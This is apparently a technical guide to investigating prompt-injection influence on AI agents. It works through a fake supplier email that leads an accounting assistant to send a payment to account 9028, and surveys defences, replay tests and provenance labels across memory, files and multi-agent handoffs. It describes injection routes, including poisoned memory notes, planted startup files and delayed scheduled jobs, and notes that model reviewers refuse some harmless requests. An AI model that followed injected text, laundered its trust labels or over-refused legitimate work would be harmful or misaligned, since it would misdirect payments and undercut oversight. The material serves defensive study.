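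The perfect security result depends on labels that a real company wouldn't have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. In one of their banking tasks, the agent changed a password because a large payment looked suspicious. It hadn't opened the payment's description, which was labeled untrusted, and the amount was labeled trusted. But if an outsider had sent that payment, the outsider would also have chosen the amount, and the log would have missed the exposure.

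Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, later tested FIDES and found that it reduced the number of calls needing approval from 32 to 19. It completed 50.1% of tasks without approval, compared with 35.5% for broad labels. Kolluri's group also tested its own design, Prudentia, which reached 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and policies and letting it ask the user to endorse an untrusted text.

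Endorsement is convenient, but it can hide exposure from an investigator. Once the user endorses an email, Prudentia relabels it as trusted, so later tool calls look unexposed. The log should keep the email's original label, as it should after a maintainer's approval on GitHub.

FIDES is designed to block actions, but Microsoft says the version in its Agent Framework also records the labels and the policy decision for every call. Each part is opt-in, so a company could track labels without blocking anything. If the company turns off the hiding of untrusted text, the marks are broad. If it leaves hiding on, the log also needs manifests for the quarantined model's calls, because that model reads the emails. FIDES is less suited to finding every flow after the fact. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), it scored 0.522 on a detection measure where 1 is perfect, while a purpose-built auditor scored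 0.928.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter tags the value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

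For the request to pay Norwood Printing, the plan might be:

```python
email = read_email("Norwood Printing")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?", email)
instant_payment("Norwood Printing", account)
```

The planning model chose `instant_payment` before the agent had opened the mailbox, so E17 can't have influenced the choice of tool. The value 9028 reaches the payment with `read_email` recorded as a source. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the interpreter also tracks dependencies between values, so the link would survive even if the quarantined model had reformatted the account number. As a by-product, the company could log the program, the calls it made and the sources of every argument. The company would still need the boundary table to find out who could have written the email.

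Conditions in the program can widen the mark again. If a plan sends a payment only when an email reports an overdue invoice, the payment depends on the email even if every argument comes from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026), a later design that also plans first, deals with this by labelling the program's current position, as Fenton's machine did. Written as a minimum, its rule for a step *s* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is:

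*t*(*s*) = min(*t*(position), *t*(*x*₁), …, *t*(*x*ₙ))

If an outsider's email determines which branch is taken, the position inside that branch has outsider level, and so does every step there. Costa and colleagues chose not to track this influence in FIDES because doing so would block too many useful calls.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Its plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About 24 of those 39.7 branches depend on a model's output. Where that model has read untrusted content, SPA's rule would mark every step inside the branch, so the marking would lose much of its precision.

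Planning first also limits what an agent can do. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL keeps successful attacks on AgentDojo near zero while completing many tasks, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All the AgentDyn tasks do, which explains why CaMeL completed none of them in Zhang and Lu's tests. Li and colleagues got the same result with four models. On a combination of the two benchmarks, *Agent-Sentry* found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of legitimate runs through. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as the other defences tested.

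These results are less discouraging for an agent with a narrow task. Paying a known supplier, for example, takes the same few steps each time, so a developer could plan them in advance.

### Agent-Sentry: asking the model for its sources

Agent-Sentry has the model label the source of each argument, without changing how the agent plans. It adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to every tool's arguments. In these fields, the model records which earlier tool call or user request each value came from, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes the fields before the tool runs and builds a *provenance graph*, which links each call to the sources of its arguments. For T3, the graph should link the payee to U1 and the account number to T1, the call that fetched the email.

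Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the text. If the model attributed 9028 to the user but the number appeared in the email, the check could catch the mismatch. An exact-text search is much less useful when the model has reworded something, or when the email influenced the choice of tool rather than an argument. Wang and colleagues rank an agent's own reports as the weakest kind of provenance record, below links that the harness records.

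Agent-Sentry then decides whether to block the call. A classifier first looks for suspicious patterns in the graph. If the result is unclear, an allowlist checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against those in earlier legitimate runs. A language model judges whatever remains. There are two versions of the classifier, one trained by machine learning and one built from rules:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Learned version: legitimate runs allowed / attacks blocked | Rule version: legitimate runs allowed / attacks blocked |
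|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | Other runs from it | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn* | Other runs from them | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

*The learned version also had a tenth of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, because there were too few legitimate runs to train on.

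The headline figures, 95.1% and 94.3%, come from the last row, where the rules were built from data that included the test runs. The third row is a better guide to performance on new runs of a familiar kind, and the second row to performance on an unfamiliar workload. Blocking remains effective in both, but the rules also stop many more legitimate runs than in the last row.

A more important gap for an investigator is that these tests measure blocking decisions, not whether the model reported its sources correctly. The Norwood email is also a difficult case for the defence. According to *Agent-Sentry*, the language-model judge won't reliably catch a genuine-looking fake invoice with the attacker's account number, and an ordinary-looking email about new bank details poses much the same problem.

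### Choosing between broad and exact marks

Most companies should start with broad marks. A program can compute them from the manifests of almost any agent, including one that the company didn't build, as long as the company can capture the model's input. Computing them takes no extra model calls and can't make a task fail. If someone later corrects a label, the program can recompute the marks. The main drawback is that investigators will have to rule out many harmless calls.

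Exact marks require control of the harness, and the results for FIDES and CaMeL suggest that the agent will complete fewer tasks. Those drawbacks are hard to justify for the log alone. Exact marking makes more sense where the company also wants to block dangerous actions, and it needn't apply to the whole agent. The accounts assistant could answer general questions about the mailbox with an ordinary context and hand payments to a separate component that never reads email directly. Agent-Sentry's self-reports are easier to add, but investigators should use them only as leads.

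A company that does redesign its agent should still compute the broad marks. If the payment component is supposed to receive no text from outsiders, the least-trusted-input rule should never mark its calls as exposed. If the rule marks one, either a label is wrong or untrusted text has got past the separation.

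## Testing whether untrusted content influenced a tool call

The exposure mark on T3 shows that E17 was in the context when the assistant chose the payment. It looks suspicious that the assistant paid account 9028 instead of 4471, and that it paid at once without asking the user why the email and the supplier record disagreed. Content matching links the account number to the email, because 9028 appears in both the email and the tool call. Paying at once leaves no matching text, so the best way to test whether the email's line about instant payments caused it is to rerun the decision without that line.

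### Matching exact values

A matching program searches every piece in M3's manifest for each argument of T3, ignoring spaces and punctuation so that "90 28" still counts. The payee, Norwood Printing, appears in the user's request, the supplier record and the email, so that match doesn't show which of them supplied the name. The account number appears only in E17, so that match is much more informative. The program should therefore list every place where a value appears, including those that could explain the value without the email.

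Short and common values match by accident. If the input contains 50 different four-digit numbers, an unrelated four-digit number has about a 0.5% chance of matching one of them. For two-digit numbers, the chance is about 50%.

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that diagnoses agent runs from recorded events, without using a language model. It links a source to an argument only if the logging code recorded that a particular field of the source went into that argument. Similar wording and the order of events don't count as links, and the program abstains when required evidence is missing. On 120 test cases, it got the whole diagnosis right, with supporting evidence, 85.8% of the time, and 3.6% of its claims lacked support.

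This rule is sensible for claims about how a value travelled. In the Norwood run, the model itself wrote 9028 into T3, so the harness has no such transfer to record. But the investigator can still report that the number appears in both places and nowhere else in the input, as long as the report doesn't present this as proof of how the number travelled.

### Matching by meaning

Exact matching fails when the model rewords what it read. To catch this, a program can convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists **a** and **b**, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

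similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

This could link a note reading "supplier wants same-day funds" to the email's line about instant payments. But texts on the same subject also score highly. U1, E17 and S4 all concern paying Norwood, so almost anything the assistant writes about the job will resemble all three.

Neither kind of matching shows whether the email influenced the decision to pay immediately. The word "instant" appears in both the email and the tool's name, but the bank chose that name, and the assistant had no other payment tool.

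Another clue is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words as it writes each new one. Measuring it requires running a model with access to its internals. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention each part of a prompt receives while the model produces its output, and trains a classifier to decide which parts the output used. The paper tests this method on model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that were used, the classifier correctly ruled out 43.9–65.6% of the unused inputs, depending on the model. If the original model is closed, an open model can process the recorded prompt and reply instead, with about the same accuracy.

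That could reduce the number of harmless calls that the least-trusted-input rule marks. It can't settle a dispute about one payment, because a model can attend heavily to text it doesn't use and barely attend to text that determines its output, as Xu and colleagues also prove. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, uses text overlap, embeddings and attention only to choose what to test. It requires removing the text and running the agent again to support a claim about cause.

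### Replaying the payment decision

For the Norwood payment, a replay of the single call M3 would go as follows:

1. Rebuild the exact input to M3 from its manifest and check it against the recorded hash.
2. Make a copy without the line about instant payments. Leave everything else in place, including account 9028.
3. Decide what will count as the same action. Here it is any request for `instant_payment`.
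4. Send each version to the same model version 20 times with the recorded settings, alternating between the two so that any change at the provider affects both.
5. Record which tool call the model requests, but don't execute it.

The replay keeps the assistant's earlier replies and tool calls fixed, because small differences in planning accumulate if the agent starts again from the beginning. The two runs can then make different calls for reasons unrelated to the suspect text. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in their paper on *AttriGuard*, a defence that replays tool calls before allowing them.

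Suppose the replay gives these invented results:

| Input to M3 | Requests `instant_payment` | Asks the user about the two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Without the line about instant payments | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 20 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 70–97% for the original input and 1–24% for the edited one. These are wide, but they do not overlap. If the line made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in ten million repeats of the whole 40-run test. The investigator can conclude that, in this context, the line made the assistant much more likely to pay without asking.

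The incident was a single run, and the assistant might have paid at once even without the line. The replay limits how likely that is, because the assistant pays in 90% of runs with the line and 5% without it. If those rates are accurate, then in at least 1 − 0.05/0.90, or about 94%, of the runs with the line that ended in a payment, the assistant would not have paid without it. With so few runs, the true figure could be noticeably lower.

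The result doesn't show that the email was fraudulent, since a genuine supplier might also ask for instant payment. It also doesn't show where the account number came from, because both versions contained 9028. Finding that out requires another replay in which the email gives a different number, such as 6153. If the payments then go to 6153, the assistant was taking the account number from the email.

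Another useful control is to delete an unrelated line of about the same length. If that also stops the payments, the assistant may be reacting to any change in the email. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) includes such length-matched substitutes among the edits it recommends for testing explanations of agent behaviour.

### Choosing what to remove

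Deleting the whole email is the simplest edit, but it removes information along with any instructions. Without E17, the assistant might pay 4471, or it might look for another email. Either result would show that the email affected its behavior, but not whether the assistant took a fact from the email or followed a command in it.

AttriGuard rewrites untrusted text instead of deleting it. At its default setting, a language model turns structured data into plain sentences and changes commands into reports. For example, an order to send a document becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send it. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary. AttriGuard then has the agent choose its next action again, using the rewritten text, and blocks the original tool call if the agent doesn't make an equivalent one. It first checks for a call to the same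 tool, then for identical arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

In tests on AgentDojo with four models, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of standard attacks to about zero, mostly with little loss of ordinary performance. Attackers who knew the defence and could try up to 200 times per case succeeded in 6.56% of cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.84% with Llama 3.3. The tests excluded tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a file contains, because the file's author legitimately controls the action in those tasks.

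Neutralising the commands in the Norwood email may not show whether it influenced the payment. The rewritten sentence, "The text states that payments should go to account 9028", still contains the account number, so the assistant could request the same payment, and AttriGuard would allow it. An investigator who used only this edit might wrongly conclude that the email had no influence. It makes sense to try neutralising the commands and changing the facts separately.

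*AgentSentry* (2026), which is unrelated to Agent-Sentry, also varies the user's request. It replays a decision under all four combinations of an original or masked request and an original or cleaned tool result. If the assistant still pays 9028 when the request to pay Norwood is masked, the email alone is enough to cause the payment.

Deleting content to test its influence can fail when the input contains another copy. Suppose the assistant's reply in M2 had included "Norwood now requires instant payment." Deleting the line from E17 would leave that sentence in M3's input, and the assistant might pay as before. Xu and colleagues prove that if an output depends only on whether at least one copy of some content remains, removing one of several copies has no effect. In their tests with duplicated content, removing one copy scored 54.0–68.8 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.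 Sightline scored 99.0–100.0 on the same cases.

The replay therefore has to remove every copy, including paraphrases in the assistant's own replies and memory notes. Matching by meaning can find copies that an exact search would miss. If the replay still shows no difference, an investigator can report only that the edits tried had no detectable effect. Sardianos and colleagues likewise don't treat a null result as exoneration.

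### Randomness, retired models and changed tools

Running each version once would be unreliable, because the same input can produce different tool calls. Hosted models can still vary even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model always pick the most likely next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025) traces most of the remaining variation to the provider's changing workload, which alters how many requests a server processes together and so slightly changes the calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

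Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed and a temperature of 1. None of the four calls they could compare gave the same reply, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. Four calls is a tiny sample, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a recorded seed.

This variation also causes false alarms. AttriGuard normally compares one original decision with one replay. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama 3.3's completion rate was roughly 20 percentage points lower with AttriGuard than without it, even when there was no attack. According to He and colleagues, this happened because the model varied from run to run, which made legitimate calls look as if an injection had caused them. An investigator has more time than a defence and can do 20 runs or more.

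The unedited runs also help check whether the replay is accurate. If the original input had led to a payment in only 2 of 20 runs, the real payment might have been a rare event, or the replay might be missing something present at the time. The investigator would need to find out which before interpreting the edited runs.

Sardianos and colleagues want the log to include the seed, sampling settings, model version hashes and every tool response, but even a complete log doesn't allow a replay once the provider has switched off the model version. Running M3 on the model's successor would show how the successor reacts to the email, which may be quite different from how the old model reacted. An open model can still estimate which parts of the recorded input the old model used, as in Sightline, though that is weaker evidence than a replay. It is best to run the replay as soon as someone questions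 the payment.

Replaying M3 alone requires no tools, because its manifest already contains the results of the earlier calls. Tools are needed if the investigator wants to know what the assistant would have done next. The harness can return the recorded results while the assistant makes the same requests as in the real run, but it has no result to return if the assistant asks for a different invoice. Querying the live supplier database could return details that someone has changed since the run. The payment tool must be a fake one so that the replay cannot send real payments.

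Restoring a saved copy of the whole environment is an alternative, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this can fail unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and continued with a fixed procedure instead of a model. The restored copies had the same hashes as the originals, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies didn't include the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the live run.

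Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, and the final scores always matched the live run, so neither comparison would have revealed the fault. Anyone restoring an environment needs to compare its step-by-step behaviour with a separate reference run.

### Replaying a whole run

An investigator who doesn't know which step of a run went wrong can use *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which intervenes at each step in turn and lets the agent continue to the end. The tool can resample the model's decision, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model. It repeats the run several times after each change and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

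Resampling an early decision also resamples everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the last step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

Redrawing is less suitable when the injection is effective. If the assistant pays at once in 18 of 20 runs when it reads the email, redrawing M3 with the email in place nearly always gives the same payment, so M3 may seem not to matter. Replacing the tool result or editing the context is more useful for a trust-boundary log because it tests the suspect text directly.

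The same tool can divide responsibility when two steps cause a failure only together. It uses the *Shapley value*, which averages how much a step adds to the outcome over every possible order of adding the steps. In one artificial test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The outcome was always bad when both steps were kept as they had happened and bad 9% of the time when both were resampled, so the difference to divide between them was 0.91. The correct answer is 0.455 each, and the tool returned 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and approximately 0 for the third.

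Those results show that the calculation works when the causes are known and simple. Shah validated it only on such artificial models, not on recorded incidents, and excluded real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Causal Agent Replay gives no figure for how faithfully its replays reproduce the original actions. An investigator could use Causal Agent Replay to look for a suspicious step in a simulated copy of the accounts system, but would then want to confirm the finding by editing E17.

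### NeuroTaint: tracing sources across a log

Replaying every tool call takes a lot of compute, so it may make sense to search whole logs first with a program that uses less. *Ghost in the Agent* describes one such program, NeuroTaint, which works on completed runs.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call with its arguments and the labels of any untrusted content it carries. Each edge links a source to a later call and records the method behind the link and a confidence score. Labels also stay with content saved to memory, so the graph could still link a payment in December to an email the agent saved a note about in November.

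When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint compares its arguments with each source that could have reached it. It looks for four kinds of match:

- a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source text earlier
- overlapping text, with a threshold of 15% for ordinary matches
- similar meaning, with an embedding similarity of at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory or a search
- similar meaning in one part of a long document, after splitting it into pieces

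The markers give very clear evidence, but adding them changes what the model reads.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a causal analysis. It replaces the suspect source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still make the same call and to give a confidence score. This takes less compute than a replay but is weaker evidence, because the prediction may not match what the agent would do, and the confidence score is only the model's own estimate.

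For T3, NeuroTaint would probably find 9028 in the email. Its causal analysis runs only when there is no content match, so it would not test whether the line about instant payments had caused the assistant to pay without asking. An investigator would need to test that separately.

#### Results on TaintBench

NeuroTaint's developers also built TaintBench, the benchmark they used for their main test. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the rest. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

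| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real flows found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (a combined score) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint because FIDES was not built to find reworded text in old logs. On two existing benchmarks that test whether an agent did something unsafe, the systems scored nearly the same.

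TaintBench's labels also come from the design of each scenario. The designers labelled a scenario positive if they meant a poisoned page to influence a call, but did not test this by replaying the agent without the page. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 scenarios that depended on its causal analysis, but this measures agreement with the designers' intentions, which is not quite the same as influence.

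Most of NeuroTaint's misses came from content that the agent had reworded several times or stored in memory. Its false alarms mostly involved outputs that were on the same topic as the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

NeuroTaint also needs logs of the model's intermediate reasoning, which many providers hide or redact. Without that reasoning, the published scores may not apply. Recall fell to 0.547 when the agent's model was changed to Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the stronger model often ignored the attack before reaching a sink, so there was no flow to find.

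### Why most alarms would be false

TaintBench's precision of 0.921 depends on half its scenarios being positive. In a company's logs, almost all calls will be harmless. NeuroTaint flagged 16 of 200 negative scenarios, or 8%. If *p* is the share of calls that are real cases, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose one call in 1,000 is a real case. Out of 100,000 calls, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 8% of the other 99,900, or 7,992 calls. Only about 1.2% of the flags would be right, so someone would have to review roughly 86 flagged calls to find each real case. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

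The real rate could be better or worse than 8%. TaintBench includes deliberately difficult negative scenarios, so ordinary calls may cause fewer false alarms. But agents often use outside text for good reasons, such as taking an invoice number from an email. NeuroTaint would correctly report that flow, but the report would still waste the time of someone looking for attacks.

A second reviewer can filter out false alarms. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check NeuroTaint's 203 flags for unsafe actions, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. But the benchmark's 200 negative scenarios are too few to show whether a detector is accurate enough to scan every call. Zero false alarms in 200 scenarios is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if one call in 1,000 were a real case, only about 6% of the flags left after review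 would be correct.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason to suspect the call. If an investigator thinks there is a 25% chance that outside text influenced the Norwood payment, a flag with these error rates raises that chance to about 80%. Companies will probably get more from running such a program on payments that someone has questioned, or on their most dangerous tools, than on everything an agent does.

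### Why a source label doesn't isolate the model's decision

Even if the harness had wrapped E17 in a notice saying that it came from outside, the notice alone would not show that the assistant had discounted it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* tests how far models respond to such labels. It uses 450 tasks, each with one tool to choose and two arguments to fill in. The researchers decided separately for the tool and each argument which pieces of context were allowed to determine it. For instance, an email might be a proper source for an invoice number but not for the choice of payment tool.

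In the main experiment, the researchers added a statement to the context and changed only its source marker, from trusted to untrusted. Some statements supported the correct action, and others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order" when the right tool was "Exchange Items". Across five open-weight models, switching the marker altered the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. These figures measure sensitivity to the marker, not how often untrusted text takes control of an agent.

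In the competing cases, marking the statement as untrusted corrected a wrong answer 4.0% of the time and spoiled a right one 1.2% of the time. But untrusted statements still affected the models' answers. Errors rose from 6.7% without a competing statement to 9.5% with one marked as untrusted, even though the prompt also included a policy on which sources the model could rely on. Without that policy, the error rate was 14.9%. The benefit varied from 18.1 percentage points for Mistral to none for DeepSeek.

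A label has this limited effect because the model receives it as more text. The label can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the email is still in the context, and nothing outside the model stops it from affecting the output. FIDES can isolate a decision because it keeps the email out of the model's context.

A correct action can hide this dependence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an old preference was for four. The model answered two. When the researchers removed the current authorisation, it answered four, and when they also removed the old preference, it answered two again. The old preference visibly affected the answer only when the current authorisation was missing. Across the experiments, 2.4% of comparisons followed this pattern. Similarly, the accounts assistant could correctly pay 4471 while S4 is available, then pay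 9028 when the database lookup fails.

The tasks were short and artificial, so these rates don't predict how often a working agent would go wrong. The authority labels are also debatable. The outside annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of about 0.6), and their consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time.

The manifest should include the exact wording of any source notice, because the model read that wording. Replaying M3 with and without the notice can then measure the notice's effect on this payment.

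## Keeping labels across memory, files and other agents

In December, a user asks the accounts assistant to pay Norwood's next invoice (U2). The harness loads note N1, which gives Norwood's account as 9028, and the assistant pays that account without opening the mailbox. E17, the email that led to this payment, does not appear anywhere in the December run.

In the December log, the payment counts as exposed if N1 has kept E17's outsider label. An investigator can then trace the note to the model call that wrote it, and use that call's manifest to find the email. But if the harness labels the note "staff" because it came from the company's own memory store, the least trusted piece in the context is the bank's tool description, and the payment counts as not exposed.

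### How a label gets lost

When an agent summarises an outsider's text, the summary can lose the record of where its content came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested this with a scripted agent that summarised an outside vendor's document into memory in one session and read only the summary in the next. When each memory entry had a cryptographic signature but no link to its sources, the system treated the summary as trusted and let the agent send an email. The signature was valid, but it established only who had saved the summary. When the entry also had a link to the vendor's document, the system blocked the email. In 20 live runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and no protection, the agent sent the email five times. It never sent the email when links were stored.

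A warning written into the text itself is unreliable. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave models notes containing a claim marked "unverified" and checked whether the meaning of that mark survived. Summarisers lost it in 10–13% of outputs, and models that compress notes for memory lost it in 36–90%, depending on the model. The compressors were small and fairly old, so current models may do better, but Hu's recommendation to keep the status in a separate field attached to the claim is sensible for trust labels too.

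Files have a similar problem, because an ordinary file has an owner and a date but no record of whose text went into it. *Flowsh* adds this record as a label in the file's extended attributes, which are small named fields that the filesystem keeps with the file. The label persists across commands and sessions, and it applies whichever path a program uses to open the file. The agent can't change it, because Flowsh replaces any label that a command writes with its own. Extended attributes can still disappear when someone emails the file or copies it to another system. If the log contains the file's hash, the harness can find the label again as long as the content hasn't changed.

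Passing work to another agent adds a boundary between two contexts. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which one agent reviews a proposed code change that contains a planted comment. The agent's summary goes into memory, a second agent retrieves it as trusted, and malicious code goes live. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested a shorter version, in which agent A passes an outsider's instruction to agent B. When the message went through a monitoring layer, the layer passed on the label and blocked B's critical call. The layer offered no protection when A paraphrased the instruction over a channel the layer didn't monitor.

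### Storing and restoring labels

The harness should handle the labels, not the model. These rules cover most cases:

1. When the assistant saves a note or file, the harness applies the least-trusted-input rule to the call that chose to save it, so N1 gets "outsider".
2. The label is permanent, as in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent memory. If the assistant later edits the note, the new version combines the old label with that of the edit, which is how Flowsh treats a changed file.
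3. A program that writes to memory may declare a lower trust level than its own but never a higher one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) enforces this rule in its memory system.
4. When a later run reads the note and its hash matches, the harness copies the stored label into the manifest before calling the model. Anything the run then saves inherits that label under rule 1.
5. If there is no label, or the hash doesn't match, the manifest records "unknown" and the reason.

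Flowsh has a stricter version of the fifth rule. When events arrive too quickly, its monitor can miss a file access, so Flowsh treats the command as if it may have read any file and gives the output the most restrictive label.

A message to another agent needs the same treatment as a saved note. The sending harness attaches the label and the identifier of the call that wrote the message, and the receiving harness records both in its own manifest.

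### Who may clear a label

If Norwood really has changed banks, someone at the company will want the assistant to use 9028 without treating it as suspect every month.

The assistant should not be able to clear the label. In *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across groups of agents, a model's explanation can supply evidence, but only an explicit release rule can let a labelled flow through. *The LLMbda Calculus* formalizes the same idea. Declaring a value trusted has no effect if untrusted data influenced the decision to declare it. If E17 had included the line "our new account has already been verified", and the assistant had responded by marking N1 as trusted, N1 would still have the outsider label under this rule.

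*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats as trusted only what the user types and exact values that someone has confirmed on the user's behalf. Text the user pastes is untrusted, and so is any summary of untrusted memory. The confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original request. If the user accepts, the system makes a new, trusted copy of the value for use with one named tool and leaves the original untrusted.

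Jiang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, untrusted memory can affect the agent only through what the screen displays. Security therefore depends heavily on the person or model reading the screen. In tests with three agent models, models acting as reviewers rejected 8–32% of harmless requests. A careless employee might instead wrongly approve account 9028 because the name beside it is Norwood's.

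An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool but not the payee, the task or the date. So once an employee had approved 9028 for `instant_payment`, the assistant could pay another supplier's bill into 9028 without asking again. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead ties each release to a single use, with a fixed actor, destination, content and policy version. For a supplier's bank account, a practical compromise would be an approval that covers one payee and expires after a year.

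Some checks can run without a person. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) accepts that an attacker may be able to make such a check fail, but requires that they cannot get a value of their choice through it. Asking a model whether the email looks genuine does not meet this requirement. Comparing the account in the email with the one in the supplier database does, because 9028 passes only if staff have already entered it there.

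The log should record the clearing as a separate event. Suppose an employee phones Norwood and confirms the new account:

```json
{
  "record": "label_cleared",
  "id": "C1",
  "run": "manual",
  "original": "N1",
  "value": "9028",
  "new_item": "N2",
  "new_label": "staff",
  "confirmed_by": "employee 311",
  "basis": "phone call to the number already on file",
  "valid_for": {"tool": "instant_payment",
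                "payee": "Norwood Printing",
                "until": "2027-12-01"},
  "policy": "clearing rules 2"
}
```

From then on, the harness loads N2 instead of N1. N1 keeps its outsider label, so the early December payment still counts as exposed. The new label shows only that an employee confirmed the number, which could still be wrong. If the fraudster had also changed the phone number on file, the employee would have called the fraudster.

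If N1 turns out to be false, deleting it doesn't remove what the assistant has since written based on it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that most defences check a memory entry only when an agent writes it, and that no method is yet guaranteed to remove a deleted entry's influence. To delete an entry, Ouyang and Hou's system adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for deletion, and leaves the original log entry in place. The company can then follow the links from N1 to later notes and review each one.

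### AgentLoupe: labels in the kernel

These rules work as long as a harness or gateway handles every read and write. An agent that can run commands may leave behind a script or a scheduled job that other programs run after the harness has exited. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, follows such leftovers from inside the operating system:

1. Like AgentSight, it captures the agent's model traffic with eBPF. It then scans each message for keywords typical of model prompts and replies. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the kernel gives that interaction a fresh number, the `chain_id`.
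2. AgentLoupe keeps these numbers in eBPF maps, which are tables in kernel memory, indexed by process, file or socket. A new process inherits the number of the process that started it.
3. When a numbered process writes a file, the file gets the number. Any process that later opens or runs the file receives it too, even if the agent had nothing to do with starting that process.
4. Sending data over a network connection stores the number with the socket, and receiving data passes it to the receiving process.
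5. When a process that already has a number sends a new prompt, the interaction gets a fresh number. AgentLoupe writes a record with a `related_chain_id` field that points to the old one.
6. One guard stops an older number from replacing a newer one, and another blocks numbers from a different session. The blocked transfers stay in the log as links.
7. A program outside the kernel groups events by number. A language model then reviews each group together with the groups linked to it.

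Bao and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, with five runs each. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time taken to understand a code repository, 8.0% to writing code and 7.7% to compiling. With label passing switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so most of the added time comes from passing on the labels. The negative figure must be chance variation, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

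The paper has two case studies. In the first, an agent set up a scheduled job, and the system's scheduler later ran a script that opened a network connection. AgentSight's time-window linking would have missed this delayed job, but AgentLoupe traced the connection back through the script to the model interaction that produced it. In the second, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read at startup. A later session loaded the file and, when the user made an ordinary request, ran a command the user hadn't asked for. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. The second case closely resembles N1, with a file in place of the memory note.

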